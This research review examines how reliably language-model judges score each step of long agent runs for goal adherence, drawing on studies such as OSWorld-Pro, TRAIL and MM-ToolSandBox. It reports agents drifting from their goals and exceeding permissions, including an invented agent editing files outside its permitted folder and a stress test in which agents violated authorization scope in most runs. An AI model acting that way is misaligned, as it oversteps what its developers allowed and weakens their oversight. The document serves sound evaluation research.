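# How reliable are language-model judges that score each step of a long agent run for adherence to its goal?

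## What is a step-by-step adherence score, and what could make it wrong?

An adherence score is a rating of how well one action by an AI agent fits the goal a person gave it. An agent is a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that pursues a task through a series of actions, usually with tools such as a search engine or a command line. A second language model, the judge, reads the record of the run and assigns the scores. Researchers score every action, or a sample of them, and plot the scores in sequence to look for goal drift, which is when an agent departs from its assigned goal during a run.

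The main reason to use a judge is the amount there is to read. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games from an empty folder. A build took about 1,000 model calls on average, and the longest took 14,407. Few people would read many such records by hand. Fixed rules can score a run when adherence to the goal shows up in something countable. For example, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) scored trading agents by the stocks they bought. But many tasks have nothing so easy to count.

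The plotted line reflects both the agent's behaviour and the judge's errors. If the judge becomes stricter towards the end of a run, the line falls even when the agent has kept to its goal, and if the judge becomes more lenient, the line can hide real drift.

### An invented example

In this invented run, a developer assigns a coding agent the goal of fixing a bug that stops users from logging in if their password contains a plus sign, while changing files only inside the folder `auth`. The agent takes twelve steps. A step is one action, together with the reasoning before it and the observation after it, such as the output of a command. The trajectory is the full record of the goal, reasoning, actions and observations, in order. The last column gives invented scores from a judge that rates each step's consistency with the goal from 1 to 5.

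| Step | Action | A human reader's view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in `auth` | adherent | 5 |
| 2 | Reads the login code | adherent | 5 |
| 3 | Runs the login tests; the plus-sign test fails | adherent | 5 |
| 4 | Reads the web framework's release notes; finds nothing useful | debatable | 3 |
| 5 | Reads a text-decoding file in another folder, `utils` | adherent | 4 |
| 6 | Edits that file in `utils` so that plus signs survive | depends on the rubric | 2 |
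| 7 | Runs the tests again; all pass | adherent | 5 |
| 8 | Adds a further plus-sign test inside `auth` | adherent | 5 |
| 9 | Renames variables in the login code | debatable | 3 |
| 10 | Restyles the password-reset page | deviating | 1 |
| 11 | Upgrades three unrelated libraries | deviating | 1 |
| 12 | Writes a summary of the login fix | adherent | 4 |

Steps 10 and 11 are easy to label. Step 4 is harder because a change in the framework could have caused the bug, and the agent had to check to find out. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, and notes that the resulting actions can be locally reasonable. In its example, a search agent finds the actress it needs on its first search and then runs three more searches on the same film, each of which would look sensible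 alone.

### From rubric to curve

The researcher first writes a rubric, the instructions for what the judge should rate and on what scale. The researcher then chooses the view, which is the part of the trajectory that the judge reads when it rates a step. A prefix view ends at the step being rated, while a hindsight view covers the whole trajectory. At step 4 of the invented run, a prefix view shows the judge only what the release notes contained, whereas a hindsight view also shows that the cause was elsewhere.

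With the rubric and the judge model fixed, the score of step $t$ is a function of the goal $g$ and the view $v_t$:

$$s_t = J(g, v_t)$$

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar form, in which the verdict depends on an item and a criterion. In this notation, $s_t$ depends on more than the action. The same action can receive a different score under a different view, and a new rubric or judge model replaces the function $J$ itself.

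The researcher then has to turn the judge's answer into a number, unless it already is one, such as a rating from 1 to 5. For a yes/no question, the researcher can use the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words. Shen and colleagues do this for a related question, whether a run needs intervention. They map the log odds of "yes" against "no" to a value between 0 and 1, which equals the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. With 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", the value is 0.75. Bai and colleagues instead have a reviewer model label each sampled action as aligned, deviating or unclear, and they calculate the adherence rate as the number of aligned actions divided by the number of aligned plus deviating ones. This rate excludes unclear actions, so if a judge labels difficult late steps "unclear", the late rate would look better than it should.

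Plotting $s_t$ against $t$ gives the adherence curve, for one run or as an average over many. Most studies then reduce the curve to a few numbers. For conversations, *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) measures distance in meaning from the goal instead of using a judge, and its summaries include the average distance, the distance at the last turn, the largest distance, and the slope over time. For the invented run, the average score is 3.58 and the fitted slope is −0.24 points per step. Another common summary is the first step that scores below a threshold, which is step 6 in this run if the threshold is 3.

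In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied most of this procedure to simulated customers, which are language models that play the customer in tests of service agents. Their judge, OpenAI's o1, read the customer's profile, the goal and the full conversation history, and rated the alignment of each reply from 1 to 5. Without intervention, the ratings stayed level or rose slightly over the conversation.

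### Serving the goal, making progress, having permission

"Consistent with the goal" can mean at least three things: that the action aims at what the developer wanted, that it brings the task closer to completion, or that it stays within what the developer permitted.

The answers differ for step 6. The edit is meant to repair the login bug and does, so it serves the goal and makes progress, but the file is outside `auth` and the agent had no permission to change it. Reading release notes at step 4 plausibly serves the goal and breaks no rule, but it makes no progress. If a rubric has only one overall rating, the judge has to combine these answers by some rule of its own, and nobody can recover that rule from the number.

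The choice changes the curve. The invented judge gave step 6 a 2, presumably for the breach. A judge that rated only service to the goal would give it a 5. That would raise the average from 3.58 to 3.83 and barely change the slope, from −0.24 to −0.25, but the first step below the threshold would be step 10 instead of step 6.

Real agents can also complete a task while exceeding their permissions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) marks an action as a violation if it exceeds the permitted data, tools, scope or time, and counts a run as drifting if it contains any violation. It scores task success separately, removing the violating steps from the record before a judge rates success so that they cannot raise the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92% of runs but committed violations in 57%, and only 40% of runs succeeded without a violation. The researchers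 planted a tempting shortcut in every task, so this stress test does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. It does show that a judge that rates helpfulness to the goal could approve many violations.

Bai and colleagues count breaches of process rules, such as starting to code when told only to plan, as deviations from the goal. By this measure, the model Kimi K3 kept to its goal in 96.1% of judged actions. Excluding process breaches raises the figure to 99.3%, so most of its apparent drift was in how it worked rather than what it was building. The researchers also checked whether each action followed the agent's original plan. For GPT-6.1 Sol on the largest tasks, adherence to the plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, while adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Plan adherence fell mostly because the agent was doing work approved after it wrote the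 plan, so someone using that score alone would have reported late drift even though the agent kept to its goal.

The rubric also needs a separate question about progress. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, has the judge identify which subgoals a step targets, whether each is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. An agent can target the right subgoal for twenty steps without making progress, which is a failure of competence. If the rubric lowers the adherence score for this, an agent that is only stuck will appear to be drifting from its goal.

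### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives a step the same score when it rates it again, and if other raters give that score too. It is valid if the score is right. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe the same distinction in medical statistics, where agreement with another rater is often called reliability and agreement with a gold standard is often called validity.

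Reliability is much easier to test than validity, since it takes only repeated calls to the judge, but a reliable judge can still give the wrong scores. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a judge of agents' efficiency five times on each of 59 trajectories. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.934, the highest of their six judges. Yet on a three-level scale the same judge matched human scores on 35.6% of the test trajectories, the lowest of the six. They suspect that it lowered its scores for faults that had little to do with efficiency. It was usually only one point off on the original four-point scale, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.62, so the problem may have been more harshness than confusion. These were ratings of whole trajectories, but the same pattern could occur when judges score single steps.

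A judge can also be steady because it fails to detect changes that matter. Chen and colleagues compare this to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and had human annotators establish which edits changed the correct verdict. At comparable levels of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. These figures may not carry over to agent runs, since scientific claims differ from tool calls. But a judge that behaved this way would give fairly flat adherence scores over a run, whether or not the agent drifted.

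*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends first testing whether a judge's ratings stay consistent when the wording of its prompt varies, and only then comparing them with human ratings. That order seems right, since ratings that change with the wording cannot closely match anyone else's. But consistency is little evidence that the ratings will match human ones. Human labels are also limited as a standard, because two careful readers could disagree about step 9 of the invented run.

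### Which errors distort a trend

Suppose that each step has a true score $s_t$ under the chosen rubric. The score that the judge returns is then

$$\hat{s}_t = s_t + c + \varepsilon_t + b(t) + h(d)$$

where $c$ is a constant offset, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, $b(t)$ is error that varies with the step number, and $h(d)$ is error that varies with the date of scoring.

A constant offset moves the whole curve up or down. This distorts the average and any result based on a threshold, but it doesn't change the slope unless some scores reach the end of the scale. If the invented judge were one point harsher at every step, the 5s would become 4s, but the 1s at steps 10 and 11 could go no lower, so the slope would shrink from −0.24 to −0.19. The first score below 3 would move to step 4.

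Random noise makes the slope uncertain but doesn't bias it. With independent noise of one point per step, the slope of a twelve-step run has a standard error of about 0.08, and averaging over 100 runs cuts this to 0.008. The first step below a threshold is more sensitive to noise, because each additional step is another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of adherent steps at random has a 46% chance of flagging at least one step in a faultless run of twelve steps, and a 99% chance in a faultless run of 100.

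For goal drift, the serious judge error is the kind that varies with the step number. It adds its own slope to the adherence curve, and a single curve can't separate that slope from the agent's. More runs only estimate the wrong slope more precisely. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a judge counted every incompatible statement as a hallucination, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's mistake. That error was correlated with the experimental condition, as a judge's error can be with step number, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, which suggests that a better model would not have fixed it. Dongre and colleagues found that ratings stayed level, but this could in principle hide a decline if the judge gradually became more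 lenient. They had a partial safeguard in a second measure, the divergence between the tested model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which also stayed within bounds.

Error that varies with the date of scoring doesn't affect the slope of a run if the judge scores all its steps in one sitting, since every step shifts by the same amount. It does distort comparisons between runs scored at different times, such as March and September, perhaps after the provider has replaced the model behind the judge. It can also distort the slope of a single run. If the judge scores a week-long run as it happens, later steps are scored on later dates, and $h(d)$ turns into $b(t)$. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines the effect of the judge model directly, with a panel of four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax-M2.

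### Measuring agreement when deviations are rare

The percentage of steps on which the judge and a human agree is a poor measure of the judge's reliability, because most steps of most runs adhere to the goal. If the human and the judge each mark 5 of 100 steps as deviating, and only 2 of those steps are the same, they agree on 94% of steps even though the judge missed 3 of the 5 deviations the human marked.

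| | Human: deviating | Human: adherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: deviating** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Judge: adherent** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 steps, or 94%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95%, and would be useless.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly deviating steps that the judge flags. If the human labels are correct, it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Specificity is the share of truly adherent steps that the judge leaves unflagged, which is 92 out of 95, or 96.8%. The judge that never flags has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, so reporting both shows that it misses every deviation.

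Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the 5 deviating steps count as much as the 95 adherent ones. The F1 for each class is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the judge's labels for that class that are correct. Here F1 is 0.40 for deviating steps and 0.97 for adherent steps, so macro-F1 is 0.68. The judge that never flags a step gets 0.49.

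Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. With $P_o$ for observed and $P_e$ for expected agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*Beyond kappa* calculates $P_e$ by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. Both raters label 5% of steps "deviating" and 95% "adherent", so $P_e$ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, because the judge's agreement is 3.5 percentage points above chance out of a possible 9.5. The judge that never flags a step has a kappa of zero.

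Published figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. When Bai and colleagues had a second model review a fifth of their sampled actions, the two reviews agreed on 92.3% of goal labels for the main agent, with a kappa of 0.443, which implies chance agreement of about 86%. Both reviewers were language models, so this is evidence of reliability only. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report a wider gap in medicine. Three people classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities, and they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.04.

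Zec and colleagues regard the low kappa as a paradox and recommend AC1, an index that stays near the raw agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic for similar reasons. For goal drift, staying close to raw agreement is a drawback. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's scenarios, two raters each give the rare label to 5 of 100 items, but never to the same item. Raw agreement is 90%, AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05. If the rare label is "deviating", only kappa, of the three, shows that the raters have not agreed on a single deviation.

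Kappa has two weaknesses here. When few steps deviate, a handful of labels can change it substantially. If the judge and the human had agreed on 3 deviating steps instead of 2, kappa would have been 0.58. Kappa also depends on how common deviations are. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a kappa of 0.90 when half the steps deviate, 0.63 when 5% do, and 0.26 when 1% do. If an agent drifts, deviations become more common late in the run, so kappa can rise even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. To find out whether the judge's errors vary with step number, a researcher must measure sensitivity and specificity separately for early and late steps, which requires enough truly deviating steps in each part of the run.

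## How closely do judges agree with human raters on single steps?

Judges come close to human raters on some questions about a step and fall well short on others. For *OSWorld-Pro*, researchers at NVIDIA had people label every step of 305 runs by agents that operate a computer. The best judge was almost as accurate as a second person at identifying which part of the task a step served. It was much less accurate at telling whether that part was still achievable and whether the step had helped. Nobody in the study rated adherence to the goal, so its results are only indirect evidence about adherence scores.

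### How people labelled the steps

The agents worked on Linux desktops through mouse clicks and key presses, and a run took 55 steps on average. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the list. The corrected lists contained 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each dependent on the one before. One task was to produce a quarterly business review, and its 13 subgoals ranged from creating a spreadsheet to giving the slides a consistent style.

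For each step, an annotator answered four questions in order:

1. **Target:** which subgoal is the agent working towards? The annotator could answer "None" if the step had nothing to do with any subgoal.
2. **Feasibility:** can the agent still complete that subgoal in its current environment?
3. **Progress:** did the step observably advance the subgoal?
4. **Completion:** did the step complete the subgoal for the first time?

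The annotators gave each step four labels, and their total of 67,264 labels implies about 16,800 steps. Early answers constrain later ones. If the target is "None", the other three answers must be "no", and a step towards an infeasible subgoal can't count as progress. Most checking doesn't count as progress either. For example, reopening a file to confirm that it saved correctly counts only if what the agent finds changes what it does next.

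A reviewer then labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's labels, compared the two sets, and sent the run back for rework if they differed on more than 5% of steps. In an earlier version of the procedure, reviewers only commented on existing labels, and they struggled to give thorough feedback on such long runs.

The table gives the agreement between the two people, followed by macro-F1 scores (as percentages) for independent reviewers and for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The judge read the whole run in one request, so it scored each step with hindsight.

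| Label | Kappa between humans | Human macro-F1 | Judge macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

For a yes/no label, random answers with the right proportion of yeses would score about 50. The scores for the last three labels probably overstate the judge's agreement with human raters, because each counts only the steps on which the judge got the previous label right. For example, the 94.3 for completion excludes every step where the judge was wrong about progress.

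### The judge was too optimistic about feasibility

The annotators called the targeted subgoal infeasible on 15.3% of steps, and the judge did so on 5.1%. Even if all the judge's flags were correct, it would have caught only a third of the infeasible steps. The macro-F1 score suggests that it caught fewer. Let $x$ be the number of steps per 100 that both the judge and the annotators called infeasible. Then

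$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{2x}{15.3 + 5.1} + \frac{2(79.6 + x)}{84.7 + 94.9}\right]$$

Setting this to 0.619 gives $x$ ≈ 3.2, or a sensitivity of about 21%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the percentages and the F1 score cover the same steps. Raw agreement would still be 86%.

More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning turned off, the same model labeled 9.7% of steps infeasible and scored 67.5, which implies a sensitivity of about 35%. More reasoning may hurt because it gives the model more chances to find ways a blocked subgoal might still succeed.

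The missed steps may not be spread evenly over a run, which matters for adherence curves. Each subgoal depends on the previous one, so an agent that reaches an impossible subgoal often can't make useful progress. Agents spent 18.8 steps on average on subgoals that turned out to be infeasible, compared with 6.2 on subgoals they completed. If such stretches tend to come late, a judge whose sensitivity stayed constant would still make more of its mistakes near the end.

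*OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility and progress are harder for the judge because they are more subjective. A menu option can seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu. If a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer about progress. Subjectivity is probably part of the explanation, but the two humans faced the same ambiguities and disagreed much less.

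Another likely cause is that the judge never received most of the annotators' rules. The annotators had written definitions, including the rule about checking, but the final prompt only told the judge to indicate whether the subgoal was "feasible, being progressed towards, and completed". A judge that counted a useful check as progress would be using the word in its ordinary sense but would still be marked wrong. The prompt did include the annotators' rule about which subgoals a step could target, and agreement on that label was nearly perfect. Missing rules can't explain everything, since the judge also did well on completion without a definition. But the gap between 74.7 and 94.1 on progress reflects the prompt as well as the model, and a better prompt might close some of it.

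### Larger models and more reasoning helped unevenly

The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-5.6: Luna (the smallest), Terra and Sol (the largest). At the highest reasoning setting, the average score over the four labels was 75.7 for Luna, 80.9 for Terra and 82.0 for Sol. Labelling all 305 runs cost about $15 with Luna, $155 with Terra and $250 with Sol.

Most of the difference came from the progress label, on which the three models scored 52.8, 69.2 and 74.7. On the target label, all three scored between 97.0 and 97.7, and the smallest model did slightly best. A model that does well on one question about a step may therefore not do well on another. Luna's progress labels were hardly better than random labels assigned at the right frequency, even though Luna could tell which subgoal the agent was working on.

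Extra reasoning mostly improved completion, where Sol's score rose from 67.8 with no reasoning to 94.3 at the maximum. Sol's progress score fell from 69.5 to 65.2 with a little reasoning, and only passed 69.5 at the high setting.

### Why totals agree better than step labels

The same judges agree much more closely with human raters when the researchers combine the judges' labels across steps. A subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks at least one step as completing it. Sol matched the human verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for independent reviewers. Sol's figure for the share of subgoals completed in each task differed from the human figure by an average of 7 percentage points, and the reviewers' figure differed by 4.

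Combining step labels into subgoal and task totals hides errors in several ways. If the judge marks a subgoal as completed one step late, it makes two step-level errors, a miss and a false alarm, but still gets the subgoal right. If it wrongly credits one subgoal and overlooks another, the task total is still correct. The totals also use only the completion label, so they don't reflect errors about feasibility or progress. Luna's progress labels, for example, were close to random, yet it matched the humans on 91.2% of subgoals.

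Accurate totals are enough for a benchmark that ranks agents by how much of a task they complete. They are only weak evidence that an adherence curve has the right shape, because the curve depends on the individual steps.

### What the labels show about adherence

Of the four labels, the target label is the closest to adherence, because it records what the agent is working towards. But the rules made it easy to assign, since a step could only target the agent's current subgoal or the next one in the list. In most cases, the annotator or judge therefore had to decide whether the agent had moved on to the next subgoal, not whether the action belonged in the task at all.

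The "None" option would have tested that second question, but the study may provide the least evidence about the steps where it applies. The prompt instructed the judge to name at least one subgoal for each step where possible, which discourages it from calling a step irrelevant. The published statistics also don't show how often people chose "None". The shares of steps with one, two, three and four targets add up to 100%, so either annotators almost never used the option or the count excludes those steps.

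In one run the researchers describe, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A judge that has to name a subgoal would probably name the one in progress and add that the step did not advance it. It would give the same labels to an agent that was trying hard and failing, so the labels would not distinguish drift from being stuck.

The hypothetical login run from the previous section shows what these labels would miss. Suppose its subgoals are to find the cause of the bug, fix it and add a test.

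- At step 10, where the agent restyles the password-reset page, an annotator would choose "None". The judge would feel pressure from its prompt to pick the last subgoal.
- At step 6, where the agent edits a file it had no permission to change, both would record a relevant target and good progress, because none of the four questions concerns permission.
- At step 7, where the agent runs the tests again, both might record no progress, although the step is exactly what the developer would want.

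The progress label also cannot be used as a measure of adherence. The annotators recorded progress on only 59.8% of steps, and the rest would include sensible checks as well as lapses.

### Finding the steps that went wrong

A judge can also list the errors in a run and where they occurred, without rating every step. Jia and colleagues tested this with their goal-plan-action framework, which divides the work among six judges. For example, one checks whether the agent followed its plan, and another checks whether it used its tools correctly. They tested the judges on 59 runs by research agents from the TRAIL dataset. Experts had marked 281 errors in these runs.

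The six judges together identified 267 of the errors (95%) and cited the right entry in the run's log for 241 (86%). A single all-purpose judge identified 154 and cited the right entry for 138, even when given a description of how the agent worked. The difference was largest for errors that the experts rated as low-impact. The six judges caught 81% of these, while two versions of the single judge caught 23% and 30%. Small errors matter for goal drift because an agent may start to drift through departures that each look minor.

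These figures measure sensitivity, not how often the judges would flag a faultless step. The plan-adherence judge caught 58 of the 65 errors in its category, but its precision was only 52%. Jia and colleagues attribute the low precision partly to gaps in the experts' labels, because the judges also found real errors that the experts had missed. However, the judge's published accuracy of 78.7% matches a calculation that covers only the 281 marked errors. If that is how it was calculated, the judge's 53 false alarms were real errors from other categories, and flags on faultless steps were not counted. In a run where most steps are faultless, such flags would lower an adherence curve the most.

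The high coverage also depends on who decides whether a judge has found an error. Three people read the judges' output and checked whether it described each marked error, which leaves room for generous matching. They credited the judge with finding 96.9% of tool errors, but the figure was 78.6% when a language model did the matching for the same judge prompt.

When Jia and colleagues compared scores for whole runs, the plan-adherence judge matched the human score on 86.4% of runs on a three-level scale. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ones, the highest of the six judges. So a judge can rank runs by plan adherence much as people do, even when nearly half of the marked errors it flags belong to other categories.

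### Agreement on whole runs

A good comparison between a judge and people gives both the same information and hides the judge's verdicts from the people. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did both in *MM-ToolSandBox*, for agents that must read images and act on them with software tools. Three experts each labelled the same 100 runs as pass or fail. They had the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a record of the agent's changes to the database.

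The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came fairly close to human agreement. It agreed with the majority of the experts on 86% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of experts agreed on 89% on average, with a kappa of 0.78. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because the majority rating of three experts is steadier than any one expert's rating.

Two judges can agree with experts at almost the same rate but err in opposite directions. Sonnet passed 2 of the 56 runs that the experts failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. A second judge, Qwen 3.5, had almost the same agreement rate, 87%, but wrongly passed 10 runs and wrongly failed 3. The experts passed 44% of the runs, Sonnet 34% and Qwen 51%. A researcher who replaced one judge with the other could see the pass rate change by 17 percentage points with no change in the agents.

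Ma and colleagues also had a judge check whether the simulated user in each run behaved plausibly. This task is closer to detecting deviating steps because failures were rare. A human annotator found 10 implausible users in 100 runs. The judge caught 4 of them and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90. It therefore agreed with the human on 77% of runs, but kappa was only 0.14. These numbers are imprecise because they come from one annotator and ten failures, but they show how a method that works for common failures can do badly on rare ones.

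*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement. It tested phone agents on requests that leave out details, such as a request to book the user's usual restaurant. Its judge checked about five criteria per task, for example whether the agent had booked the right restaurant for the right number of people. Over 100 runs, the judge agreed with human labels on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of overall success verdicts (kappa 0.94). These criteria were probably easier to judge than whether a step is consistent with a goal, because they were specific and the judge was given the correct answers.

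All of these verdicts are about whole runs. Suppose a human and a judge are asked whether the agent in the invented login run did anything outside its task. The human would say yes because of steps 10 and 11. A judge that objected only to steps 4 and 9 would also say yes. They would agree about the run even though the judge missed both deviating steps and flagged two debatable ones, so its adherence curve would dip in the wrong places.

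### What human labels can settle

Human labels also contain errors, which limit how good an accurate judge can appear. Suppose that 5 of 100 steps truly deviate, and that a human annotator misses 1 of them and wrongly flags 1 other step. A perfect judge would agree with this annotator on 98 steps, with a measured sensitivity of 80% and a kappa of 0.79. A judge that made the same two mistakes as the annotator would have a kappa of 1. Once a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, a higher score could mean either that it is more accurate or that it shares their errors.

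Human agreement in *OSWorld-Pro* is also probably higher than it would be for ordinary tasks. The annotators passed tests and trained on sample runs with known answers. They also skipped any task whose goal scored below five out of five for clarity and safety. Many disputes about adherence start with a goal that people can read in two ways, and this filter would have removed most of those disputes.

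Some steps, such as the debatable step 9 of the invented run, may have no correct label. A majority vote would hide the raters' disagreement on such steps, so it would be better to keep each person's label and report the judge's agreement separately for the steps on which people agreed. A judge that differs from people only on disputed steps is much less of a problem than one that misses deviations that everyone recognizes.

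Fatigue could also affect the labels. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task. The study did not measure whether their accuracy fell late in a run, and its agreement figures combine all steps. If tired annotators miss more deviations in late steps, a judge that catches them will appear to raise more false alarms there. The judge would then seem to become stricter as the run goes on, when in fact the annotators had become less accurate. A second annotator could guard against this by labelling a sample of late steps when fresh, after reading enough of the run to understand them.

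None of these four studies collected a human rating of goal adherence for every step. TRAIL comes closest because its experts marked where errors occurred, and its error categories include goal deviation. But the experts did not rate the remaining steps, and Jia and colleagues regrouped the errors into their own categories, so their results do not include a separate figure for goal deviation.

Collecting such ratings would take a lot of labor. The labels for *OSWorld-Pro* took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about 18 minutes per step including the second annotation. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take about 300 hours. If 5% of them deviated, that would be 50 steps, perhaps 25 in the first half of the runs and 25 in the second. That is too few to tell whether a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 70% to 50% was due to chance, and a fall of that size could leave a good deal of drift undetected.

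## How much of the run should the judge see, and what should it be asked?

For a finished run, the evidence so far favours showing the judge the whole run and asking a narrow question about each step, such as whether the action helped. In a study of household tasks, scores changed a great deal depending on how much of the run the judge saw and what it was asked. However, a judge that has read the ending may let it influence its scores for earlier steps, which matters when the aim is to find out when an agent began to drift. A judge that reads only up to the step it is scoring can't make that error, but it tends to score sensible detours too low.

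### Five views of the same run

The table shows five views of the invented login run, in which the agent had to fix a bug while changing files only inside `auth`. The judge reads the goal in all five.

| View | What the judge reads | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step alone | One action with its reasoning and result | Step 6 edits a file outside `auth` | Whether step 7 checks a fix or pointlessly repeats step 3 |
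| Recent window | The last three steps, say | Step 7 follows an edit, so rerunning the tests makes sense | At step 12, any sign that the agent fixed the login bug |
| Prefix | Everything up to the step | Step 5 follows a failed test and a fruitless look at the release notes | That the file opened at step 5 will lead to the fix |
| Whole run | Everything | Step 5 found the cause, and step 7 confirmed the fix | Nothing, but steps 10 and 11 may colour the score of step 9 |
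| Summary | A short account of earlier steps, plus the current one | Most of what the prefix reveals, if the account is good | The breach at step 6, if the account only mentions a fixed bug |

Researchers differ on where a prefix ends. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of agents, the judge reads what the agent could read when it acted, including the list of available tools, plus the agent's output. It doesn't read the result of the action, any later step, or its own earlier verdicts. This matches live monitoring, where a monitor may have to decide before the action takes effect. At step 4 of the login run, such a judge would read the agent's decision to open the release notes but not the notes themselves, which contained nothing useful.

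A judge with a limited window often sees the full prefix when it scores early steps, but only the more recent steps when it scores later ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for finding the faulty step in a failed run. The method gives the scoring model at most 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of text. If the run is too long, it drops the oldest steps one at a time, but always keeps the task description and the step being scored. If the model is stricter under one of these views, the agent's behavior will seem to change when only the view has. A window can also leave out a permission given earlier. If the developer had told the agent at step 2 that it could edit `utils`, a judge whose window began at step 3 would wrongly flag the edit at step 6.

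Summaries keep each request short however long the run is. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) splits a run into consecutive batches and avoids separating an action from its result. A model assesses each batch using a memory carried over from the earlier ones, then merges the assessments. But the model selects what goes into the memory and may leave out something a later judgment needs. If it recorded step 11 of the login run as "updated dependencies", nothing in the memory would show the judge of a later step that the upgrades were unrelated to the bug.

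There is some evidence that larger context windows help, although none of it concerns adherence scores for single steps. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a model that scores whole runs by coding agents. The model performed substantially better when its window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, partly because many long runs did not fit the small window and got no score. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were more accurate on prompts that fitted their window than on prompts that the researchers had to cut, but the long prompts may have been harder to judge. A cleaner test would be to rescore the same steps with more or less of the run visible.

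### What hindsight adds

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the run after each step the judge could read. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands such as "go to microwave". Some tasks have a prerequisite. For example, to put a heated mug on a table, the agent has to heat the mug first.

Models often get this wrong when they choose the actions themselves. The researchers collected 116 situations in which an agent was at the destination, holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and scores instead of text, gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the required step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, JEV gave the required step 77.6%. So JEV could identify the right step, but it favored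 the easier part of the goal, placing the object, when the goal included both.

The researchers then used JEV and five other models as judges. They took runs that had continued from these situations and ended in success, and asked the judges whether the agent's first action had helped achieve the goal. JEV's average score rose from 0.41 when it saw the run up to and including that action to 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five models' averages rose too.

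All of these runs succeeded, so the scores could have risen just because the judge gave extra credit to everything in a successful run. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility, and another of their measures helps to rule it out. They ranked the actions in each run by score and counted how many places each action moved when the view changed. If the judge had raised every score by the same amount, the order would have stayed the same.

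Adding only the immediate result of each action moved actions in JEV's rankings by 1.95 places on average, and showing the whole run moved them by 3.30. The runs had about 17 actions each, so a random shuffle would move actions by about 5.7 places, and showing the whole run moved them more than half that far. The size of these moves doesn't show whether the new rankings are better.

### The mug and the microwave

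In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it, and put it back. The table gives JEV's scores for the second half of this run, which show what changed.

| Step | Action | Prefix | Prefix plus immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Takes the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
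| 8 | Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 11 | Goes back to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
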